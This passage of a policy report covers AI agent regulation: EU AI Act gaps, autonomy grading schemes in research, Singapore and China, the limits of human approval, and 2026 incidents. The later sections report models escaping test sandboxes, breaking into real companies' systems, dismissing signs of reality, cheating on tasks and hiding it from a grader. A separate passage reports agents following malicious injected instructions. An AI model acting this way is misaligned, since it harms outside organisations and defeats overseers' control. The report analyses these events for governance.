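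The firm may also get no help from the vendor. Article 25 normally requires the original vendor to give a new provider the information and technical access it needs, and the Omnibus specifies that this includes information about known faults and access for testing. But a vendor is exempt if it has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk system. The firm would then be responsible for a system that only the vendor can examine. The manager will probably use the shortlist anyway, and no authority is likely to find out.

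The objection is strongest when nobody asks for a shortlist. The manager might tell the agent to clear an inbox, and the agent might respond by ranking the applications it finds there and drafting refusals to the weakest candidates. The vendor excluded this use and the manager didn't choose it. The Commission's rule about linked actions doesn't settle the matter either, because it applies when the actions together serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. The Commission could fairly reply that such behaviour is foreseeable in an agent with access to a company's email, but this stretches the idea of intended purpose a long way.

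The Commission is right that the Act can cover agents, and the critics' argument applies better to the Act's duties than to its categories. A vendor can know in advance what its agent is able and permitted to do, even if it cannot know every task the agent will receive. One remedy would be to accept a vendor's exclusion of hiring only if the agent refuses to rank applicants and the vendor has tested that refusal. An employer that wanted shortlists would then have to buy a tool that had been assessed for hiring. A user could still get around the refusal by calling the applicants "suppliers", but could hardly claim to have changed the agent's purpose by accident.

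The agent's supervisor would depend on who made the underlying model. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose maker also developed the model. If a start-up builds an identical agent on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises it. This puts the agents of the largest AI companies under one regulator, which should help if the AI Office has enough staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office still needs more resources and technical expertise.

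Most of the lawyers and researchers Soares interviewed were concerned with a different gap, whether the Act applies to a model that its maker is still testing. The Commission says the duties for advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. But Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, though a company that meant to run a sealed test could say it never planned a real-world one. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

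The critics seem to have the better reading for unreleased models, since the exclusion explicitly mentions AI models. The Commission has a stronger case when a company is testing a new version of a model it already sells in Europe. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to ask companies to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a company can answer such a request by saying it has switched to a different model. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead require safeguards such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes the problem. This would directly limit the agent's action-space, whatever purpose its maker stated.

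## AI agents: how Singapore and China grade them

Cutting off an agent's internet access, as Pandit suggests, limits what it can do but not how much it does without approval, so it may still work all night unsupervised. An agent that has to ask before every step may still be able to empty a bank account. Singapore and China each published a policy specifically for AI agents in May 2026. Both treat autonomy as only one of several factors, whereas some researchers have proposed scales that grade agents mainly by autonomy.

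### Five levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. It illustrates its five levels with an agent whose user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and only the user's role changes.

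| Level | User's role | Who does the research | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, while the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request | By directing everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both: the agent reads reports while the user analyses data | By editing the plan or taking over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for the user's views as it goes | By pausing the agent and requesting changes |
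| 4 | Approver | The agent, unless it gets stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | By approving or rejecting |
| 5 | Observer | The agent alone | By switching the agent off |

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A carmaker makes the same kind of choice when it keeps capable software at SAE Level 2. Even a weak agent can run alone if its task is simple enough.

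They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on what the agent's tools let it do. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. They regard limiting autonomy and limiting agency as separate ways to govern agents, and the autonomy level covers only the first.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue "autonomy certificates". Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would then run its own tests. A developer that later gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

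A certificate could also help testers decide what to focus on. They might concentrate on how well the agent plans over long periods if it is at level 4 or 5, and check whether it asks for feedback at the right moments if it is at level 2 or 3.

To find an agent's level, an assessor would first give it tasks to do alone. If it reached a set success rate, it would be at level 5. If not, a person would help a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeded. The agent's level would depend on the least help it needed.

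This test partly measures competence. A careless agent that never asks permission might make mistakes, fail the first round and get a lower level than a careful agent that succeeds alone, even though the careless agent is just as unsupervised and probably more dangerous. A better test would count the consequential actions an agent takes without waiting for a person, whether or not it finishes the task.

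### Separating capability from permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a system developed at the oil company ExxonMobil that gives each agent two grades. One grade, from C1 to C5, describes what the agent is technically able to do. The other, from A1 to A5, describes how much autonomy the company allows it:

- **A1:** a person calls on the agent for individual tasks.
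- **A2:** the agent gives advice, and people act on it.
- **A3:** the agent acts under supervision.
- **A4:** the agent pursues a goal within fixed limits, and nobody approves each step.
- **A5:** the agent runs an operation within policies that people have set.

Capability sets a ceiling, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Assessors decide whether the risk at the ceiling is acceptable. If it isn't, they move down a level and assess the risk again. An agent that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

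ExxonMobil runs two of its systems one level below the highest they are capable of. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could operate at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The other answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It could operate at A3 but only gives advice, because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is down a well.

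This sensible procedure prevents a more capable model from automatically getting more freedom. The ceiling is also useful for simple software such as Knight Capital's order router, which would barely have reached C1 but traded without anyone approving its orders.

However, an agent's level mainly reflects the result of the company's existing risk questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues also report no error rates or incidents that would show whether holding an agent back prevented harm. They criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no way to assess capability or real-world consequences, but both groups agree that capability should not determine how much autonomy an agent gets.

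### Singapore's ten risk factors

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance that collects best practice for organisations that deploy agents. The current version, 1.5, takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. It uses a coding agent as an example:

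| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Sees lists of files but needs approval to read one | Browses the web and changes files, but with approval at each step or by a fixed procedure |
| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file, but cannot change files or reach outside systems | Browses the web, writes code, tests it and releases it independently |

It then lists five factors that affect how severe a failure would be:

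- how much error the use can tolerate
- whether the agent can see sensitive data
- whether it can reach external systems
- whether it can change things or only read them, and how many kinds of action it can take
- whether people can reverse what it does

Five more factors affect how likely a failure is: the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its task, its exposure to external systems, its reliance on an outside supplier, and the complexity of the system as a whole. External systems appear on both lists because an agent can do damage there and also pick up malicious instructions from them.

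Autonomy is therefore one of ten factors, and IMDA counts it only towards likelihood. IMDA reasons that an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable and so makes more errors. In the earlier formula, autonomy would then increase the share of actions that are errors (*p*) as well as reduce the share that people catch (*c*).

IMDA gives the factors no weights and sets no threshold. Each organisation has to decide for itself whether the risk that remains is tolerable.

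### Grading two agents

Suppose a company uses one agent to search its internal files overnight and write a summary. The agent can only read the files, but nobody approves what it does. Another agent prepares payments to suppliers, and a finance officer has to approve each one.

On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the file reader is at level 5 and the payment agent at level 4. If testing followed the level, the file reader would get more of it. IMDA's factors give a different picture:

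| Factor | File reader | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for error | Usually high | Low |
| Sensitive data | Depends on the files | Bank details and invoices |
| External systems | None | The bank, and invoices from outside |
| Scope of actions | Reads only | Moves money |
| Reversibility | Nothing to reverse, unless it reveals a secret | Often impossible once the money has gone |
| Autonomy | High | Low |

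In most companies, the payment agent should come first. The file reader's worst mistake is probably a misleading summary, while the payment agent could send a large sum to a fraudster. The payment agent also reads invoices from outsiders, which could contain hidden instructions to change an account number.

The order could change if the files included patients' records, because an agent that cannot change a file can still leak what is in it. A summary might reveal a diagnosis to an employee with no right to know it, and nobody can reverse that.

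In a case study in the framework, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested for this in an agent that answers staff questions at City Developments Limited, a property company. The testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. From restricted accounts, they gradually worked towards forbidden subjects. For example, they used an account limited to property to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received.

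The payment agent needs different tests, and the most important are of the limits on what it can pay. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the authorised limits. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so it cannot leak them. The ceiling works even if the person in charge isn't watching, as would the position limit that Knight Capital lacked.

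### Tests before release

IMDA recommends that organisations test four things before they deploy an agent:

- **Task execution:** whether it completes the task accurately.
- **Policy compliance:** whether it follows its procedures and asks for approval when it should.
- **Tool use:** whether it chooses the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order.
- **Robustness:** how it copes with errors and unusual cases.

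Testers should examine the agent's whole sequence of steps as well as its final answer. The payment agent might pay the right supplier after looking through files it had no reason to open, and a test of the result alone would miss that. Testers should also repeat each test, because an agent can behave differently on the same task. Agents that will work together should be tested together.

Google and three Singapore government agencies tried some of this with agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. One task was to help people apply for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases the agent included personal details that the application did not need. Its reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it knew. In another task, the agent had to question other chatbots, including some test chatbots that contained malicious instructions.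 It sometimes followed these instructions and visited web addresses they supplied.

IMDA doesn't report how often such failures occur, but these results show why testers need to watch what an agent does along the way. Someone who checked only whether the agent had submitted an application form could count the task as a success and miss the failure.

IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually, because no test can cover every situation an agent might encounter. GovTech, the government's technology agency, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to developers elsewhere in government.

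### When a person should approve

IMDA suggests human approval checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments and deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It does not recommend approval for every action, because people cannot keep up and soon stop reading the requests. Users can add their own checkpoints, for example for purchases above a certain price. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action.

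By default, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely but needs approval to change them, and that approval lasts only for the session. A developer can permanently approve a type of command, but the agent must ask again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. Because one agent can have much more autonomy for some actions than for others, it is hard to give the whole agent a single autonomy level.

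Dayos, a business software company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve them with the user, with audits every two weeks |
| 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
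| 10% | Security changes, releases of new software | Nothing |

Engineers therefore review 30 of every 100 requests and can give each one more attention. But the scheme depends on sorting requests correctly, and Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an engineer can withdraw it the next day, but that person may already have read the files.

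### Does approval make agents safer?

Approval reduces harm only if the approver notices what is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that noticing problems becomes harder the longer someone works with an agent. Users have their own work to do, and the agent produces plans and explanations faster than they can read them. After approving many routine requests, they approve the next one without much thought.

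Users may also lose practice at the task. The better the agent is, the less often they do the work themselves, so they are less prepared for the rare case in which the agent needs correcting. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make things worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, tired reviewers will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the next version of the agent may get better at winning approval without making better plans. They do not show that this has happened, but OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o makes it plausible.

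One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent is already partway through a plan, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits. Their reply is fair, but the paper has no experiment of its own, and some of its evidence comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

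The size of the problem is uncertain. Neither Mitchell and colleagues nor IMDA reports how often people approve an agent's harmful actions, and Anthropic's figures on interruptions do not show whether users step in at the right moments. The experiment with radiologists did measure missed errors, with bad results, but it tested people grading mammograms, which is a different task from approving payments.

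IMDA suggests that organisations track the override rate, which is how often people reject or change what an agent proposes. It warns that a low rate may mean people are approving everything. A low rate could equally mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those 20. Another rejects 4 of them and 16 correct actions. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the second reviewer has let 16 errors through.

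A better measure is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. This directly estimates *c* in the earlier formula. If reviewers catch all 60 planted errors, the zero-failure calculation from the section on cars gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%, of errors like those. If they catch 30, approval only halves the number of errors that get through. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the test has to run during ordinary work, when reviewers are as tired and busy as usual.

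Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to the job:

- Reviewers could record their own decision before they see the agent's.
- They could take enforced breaks, and regularly do the task without AI.
- The person who approves an action should not be someone who benefits from it.

They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start trying to meet the metric instead of reviewing well. For instance, a reviewer with a target for overrides could meet it by rejecting harmless actions.

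Until an organisation has tested its approvers, it should not treat approval as a reason to test the agent less. Feng and colleagues similarly say that, on their scale, a level 4 agent that can do something risky after one simple approval from a user is about as risky as a level 5 agent that does the same thing alone.

### Different advice for different users

IMDA considers direct interaction mainly in its advice on what to tell people. It distinguishes people who interact with an organisation's agent, such as customers asking for a refund, from people who build agents into their own work, such as programmers.

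For customers, it emphasises transparency. The organisation should tell them that they are dealing with an agent, what the agent may do, how it uses their data and who to contact if something goes wrong. Programmers should get the same information, plus training in how agents fail and how to supervise them. They also need enough practice to do the work themselves if the agent breaks down.

This division makes sense because a customer cannot supervise the company's agent. But it covers only what users need to know, not the effect that long conversations with an agent have on them.

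Direct interaction can also put the company that runs an agent at risk. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock, with access to as much company information as possible. It judged its first public agent, Howard, to be riskier, even though Howard only answers questions, because outsiders could manipulate it. The company therefore limits Howard to a specially chosen set of data, and employees check each outside message before the agent receives it. These controls are meant to protect the company, unlike companion chatbot laws, which are meant to protect users.

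### China's three classes of decision

China's policy has the long title of Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The Cyberspace Administration and two other national bodies issued it on May 8, 2026. According to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers should distinguish three classes of decision:

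1. decisions that only the user may make
2. decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation
3. decisions that the agent may make autonomously

Users keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them. These classes apply to decisions, so one agent can fall under all three. The payment agent might read invoices autonomously, need authorisation to pay them, and leave the choice of a new supplier to its user. This example is a guess, because the Opinions do not specify which decisions belong in which class.

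How much testing an agent needs depends on its sector and potential impact, not its class. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where agents may be used and can require companies to file information with the authorities, test their agents and recall faulty ones. For lower-risk uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

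China therefore looks at an agent's autonomy to decide who may make a decision, and at its use and industry to decide how closely to examine it. This division is sensible, but "office work" is a poor label for low risk because it covers both the payment agent and an agent that ranks job applicants. General office agents are awkward for the EU for the same reason.

The Opinions also warn against emotional dependence among children and the elderly, which China's separate measures on human-like interaction address in more detail.

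### Are the Opinions binding?

The translated text of the Opinions has no commencement date and no penalties, and it leaves the supporting policies for later. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), which the central government published on its website, calls the document "implementation guidelines" and also mentions no start date. Some reports describe the Opinions as binding from July 15, 2026. This appears to be a mistake, probably from confusing them with the measures on human-like interaction, which took effect that day.

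The Opinions are best understood as instructions to the authorities about what to regulate and how. A company cannot be fined for breaching the Opinions themselves, but they carry more weight than Singapore's advice because regulators can enforce the same aims through other rules.

On November 6, China's industry ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed (周, 2026, *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*). The ministry calls for risk assessments and better testing before these devices may connect to telecoms networks. Before a company upgrades an agent on devices already in use, experts must assess its plan. The ministry also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps.

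The notice covers devices that come with an agent, whatever the agent's level of autonomy. *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026), on the People's Daily website (人民网), lists replying to messages, ordering takeaways and booking flights as things such agents might do. An agent built into a phone may have access to much of its owner's life, which is probably a better reason to test it than its level of autonomy.

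Progress on grading agents more generally has been slower. In October, Beijing's city government was still only "exploring" a system for supervising agents by grade and category, according to the Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) report *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026).

### One scale or several?

The main objection to grading agents on a single scale is that agents differ in several ways. A regulator who knows only that an agent is at level 5 cannot tell whether it is summarising files or running a chemical plant. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes five differences: how an agent interacts with its environment, how it learns, its autonomy, how it pursues goals, and how consistent it stays over time. Even this list leaves out whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions.

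Even a single grade that takes human approval into account can fail to show whether an agent has it. At A3 on ExxonMobil's scale, a person must approve an agent's actions, or the actions must be reversible or have some other limit on the damage they can do. A person might therefore approve everything one A3 agent does and nothing another does.

The best argument for a simple scale is that it is easier to enforce. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers, lawyers and risk managers all have to grade agents, and that people may ignore a complicated scheme or apply it inconsistently. If an assessor rated each of IMDA's ten factors low, medium or high, there would be 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible results, too many for any regulator to write a rule for each.

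The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, shows that a short scale can work inside a large organisation. It sorts its employees' agents into five levels. The lowest levels get a light review, the middle ones an impact assessment, and the higher ones a technical review and, where appropriate, testing. At the top, MSD also requires software that enforces its rules while the agent runs. Autonomy is only one of several properties MSD considers when it assigns a level, along with the agent's permissions and data.

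Even when an autonomy scale is simple to read, an agent's place on it can be hard to check. When a Claude Code user turns off approvals, for example, the agent moves up the scale, but an inspector would see no change in the product. Permissions are often easier to verify because an inspector can look at the access controls to find out whether an agent can make payments or delete records. *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉* (祝, 2026) describes China's first national standards for connecting agents, which could help here because they include a common way to identify agents and describe their capabilities.

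Regulators could use more than one scale without having to handle 59,049 combinations. The IMDRF grid for medical software has two axes and nine cells. A similar grid for agents could put the worst action an agent can take on one axis, and whether a tested approver or a hard limit would stop it on the other. The payment agent would start near the top of the grid and move down once the company had capped its payments and shown that the finance officer catches planted errors. The file reader would start near the bottom, unless it had access to something like medical records.

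## AI models that entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026

A limit on what an agent can reach protects people only if it works. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The models were not meant to have open internet access.

AI companies run such tests to learn how much damage a model could do if someone misused it. They usually switch off some of the safeguards that the public version has, because those would hide what the model can do. The model then works alone for hours and has no users, so a rule based on direct human interaction would not apply to it.

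### What the companies disclosed

According to OpenAI (2026), its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws, in an environment without direct internet access. Starting July 8, they used an unknown flaw in supporting software to get online, and by July 13 they had broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or nearly five a minute.

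Hugging Face detected the attack and announced it on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19, linked it to the attack the next day and said so publicly on July 21.

In its technical report, OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for cheating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents joined the attack even though their written reasoning recognised that it was out of scope. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

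OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the findings. Each model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where the models could look. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests.

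Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it. A research model broke into another company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

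In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it revised that diagnosis and identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they had written.

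Meta and Google had also used Irregular. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark model exploited a flaw in another company's systems, and that Meta blamed an error in Irregular's set-up. Google's Gemini guessed or found login details and entered three companies' systems during a test in May, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google says the model stopped each time it recognised that a company was real.

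A rule triggered by public release would also have worked poorly in these cases. OpenAI and Anthropic never planned to release their research models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the Hugging Face attack, was already on sale. SiliconANGLE identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1, released in July. But a check of the public versions would have examined different systems from those used in the tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

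### Autonomy, access and disregard of evidence

All of these models were highly autonomous. Anthropic's runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and nobody approved individual actions. An approver would probably have asked why a model in a sealed exercise was publishing software on a public website. But autonomy alone cannot explain the break-ins, because Anthropic's first review found them in only six of the 141,006 runs.

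The table separates how each model got online from what it did when there were signs that its surroundings were real.

| Model | How it reached the internet | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Exploited a flaw in the test environment | Carried on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Recognised a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise and carried on |
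| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Dismissed the evidence and carried on |
| Anthropic's research model | Misconfiguration | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped |
| Google's Gemini | Misconfiguration | Stopped, according to Google |

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. This is very likely true, so checking the isolation is the most urgent fix. But developers cannot rely on isolation alone, especially for models whose work requires the internet. OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to contain them. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

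To test how much the models' disregard of evidence mattered, Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's restraint may have been partly luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

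In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three models faced the same task, so the difference came from the models.

These figures help explain why ordinary testing missed the problem. At a rate of one in 23,500, a tester would need about 70,500 runs to be 95% confident of seeing at least one break-in, according to the zero-failure formula from the section on cars. At a rate of 80%, two runs would be enough, but the tester would first have to think of the right conditions. Anthropic says it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

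### How widely behaviour varies in the same settings

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests, in December 2026. It includes a measure of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over the same 25 scenarios. Cheating can mean tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

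The table gives results for five of the models. Most of the figures also appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

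The model that cheated most often did so nearly 80 times as often as the one that cheated least. A regulator who knew only that all five could work unsupervised could not tell which needed the most attention. Knowing the developer would not help much either, because two of Google's models cheated at very different rates.

A good score on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hacking tests, however. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the tracker's best performer, AISI tested it in fully simulated hacking exercises. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI had also tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks and that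 all five cheated. Regulators would need test results from conditions close to those in which a company plans to run the model.

### How METR measures autonomy

AI developers and evaluators usually measure a model's autonomy by how long a task it can complete alone, although this is, strictly speaking, a capability. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, which may be much longer than the model takes.

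METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. A simple version of the curve is:

**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

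METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year.

A company should not conclude that it can leave such a model alone with a 27-hour job. If *k* is 1, an illustrative value, the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person 6.75 hours and a 90% chance on a three-hour task. It reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less.

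The horizon also doesn't measure what a model is permitted to do, whether it stays within the limits of its task, or how much harm its failures cause. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than Mythos 5 and presumably at least as good at long tasks, yet they took harmful actions less often in Anthropic's simulation. A long horizon is a good reason to test how a model behaves over long runs instead of inferring its behaviour from the horizon.

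### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

Some developers commit themselves to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, originally tracked "model autonomy" as a danger in its own right. The April 2025 version moved long-range autonomy to a list of subjects for further research and set thresholds for AI self-improvement instead:

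- **High:** the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have done in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard.
- **Critical:** the model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. OpenAI must then halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

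OpenAI starts with automated tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and can follow them with deeper studies, such as experts trying to draw out dangerous abilities. Its published safety assessment of GPT-6.2 has sections on self-improvement and on use inside OpenAI, according to the contents list in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it, and Anthropic said it had met it because of what it expected from future models. Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about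 twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said the report had understated the acceleration.

These thresholds make sense because a company that automates its research could produce much more capable models before anyone outside knows. But they measure what a model can contribute to research, and the failure in the 2026 tests was that models didn't keep to their tasks. The companies also set their own thresholds and largely decide when they have reached them.

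### The law on unreleased models

Federal oversight before release is mostly voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their public release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework for early government access. But also in June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1.

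The states have gone further, and members of Congress have proposed several laws. The descriptions below of the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills come from Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main provisions that bear on models before release |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | A published safety plan that covers internal use; incident reports within 15 days |
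| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | A published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in Congress | Developers must be able to shut models down and must report certain severe events |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Federal approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

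SB 53 is unusual because it explicitly covers models that only their developer uses. A large developer's plan must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal risk assessments, normally every three months. RAISE largely follows California's approach. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028.

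SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the attack risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition therefore depends at least as much on severity as on autonomy.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the amount of computing used in training is a poor measure of either property. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Some models that advanced the frontier may therefore fall outside the law.

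SB 53 might not have required a report of the break-ins even for a model above that size. The incidents it makes reportable mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI says its agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from an automated grader, but it is debatable whether that falls into this category.

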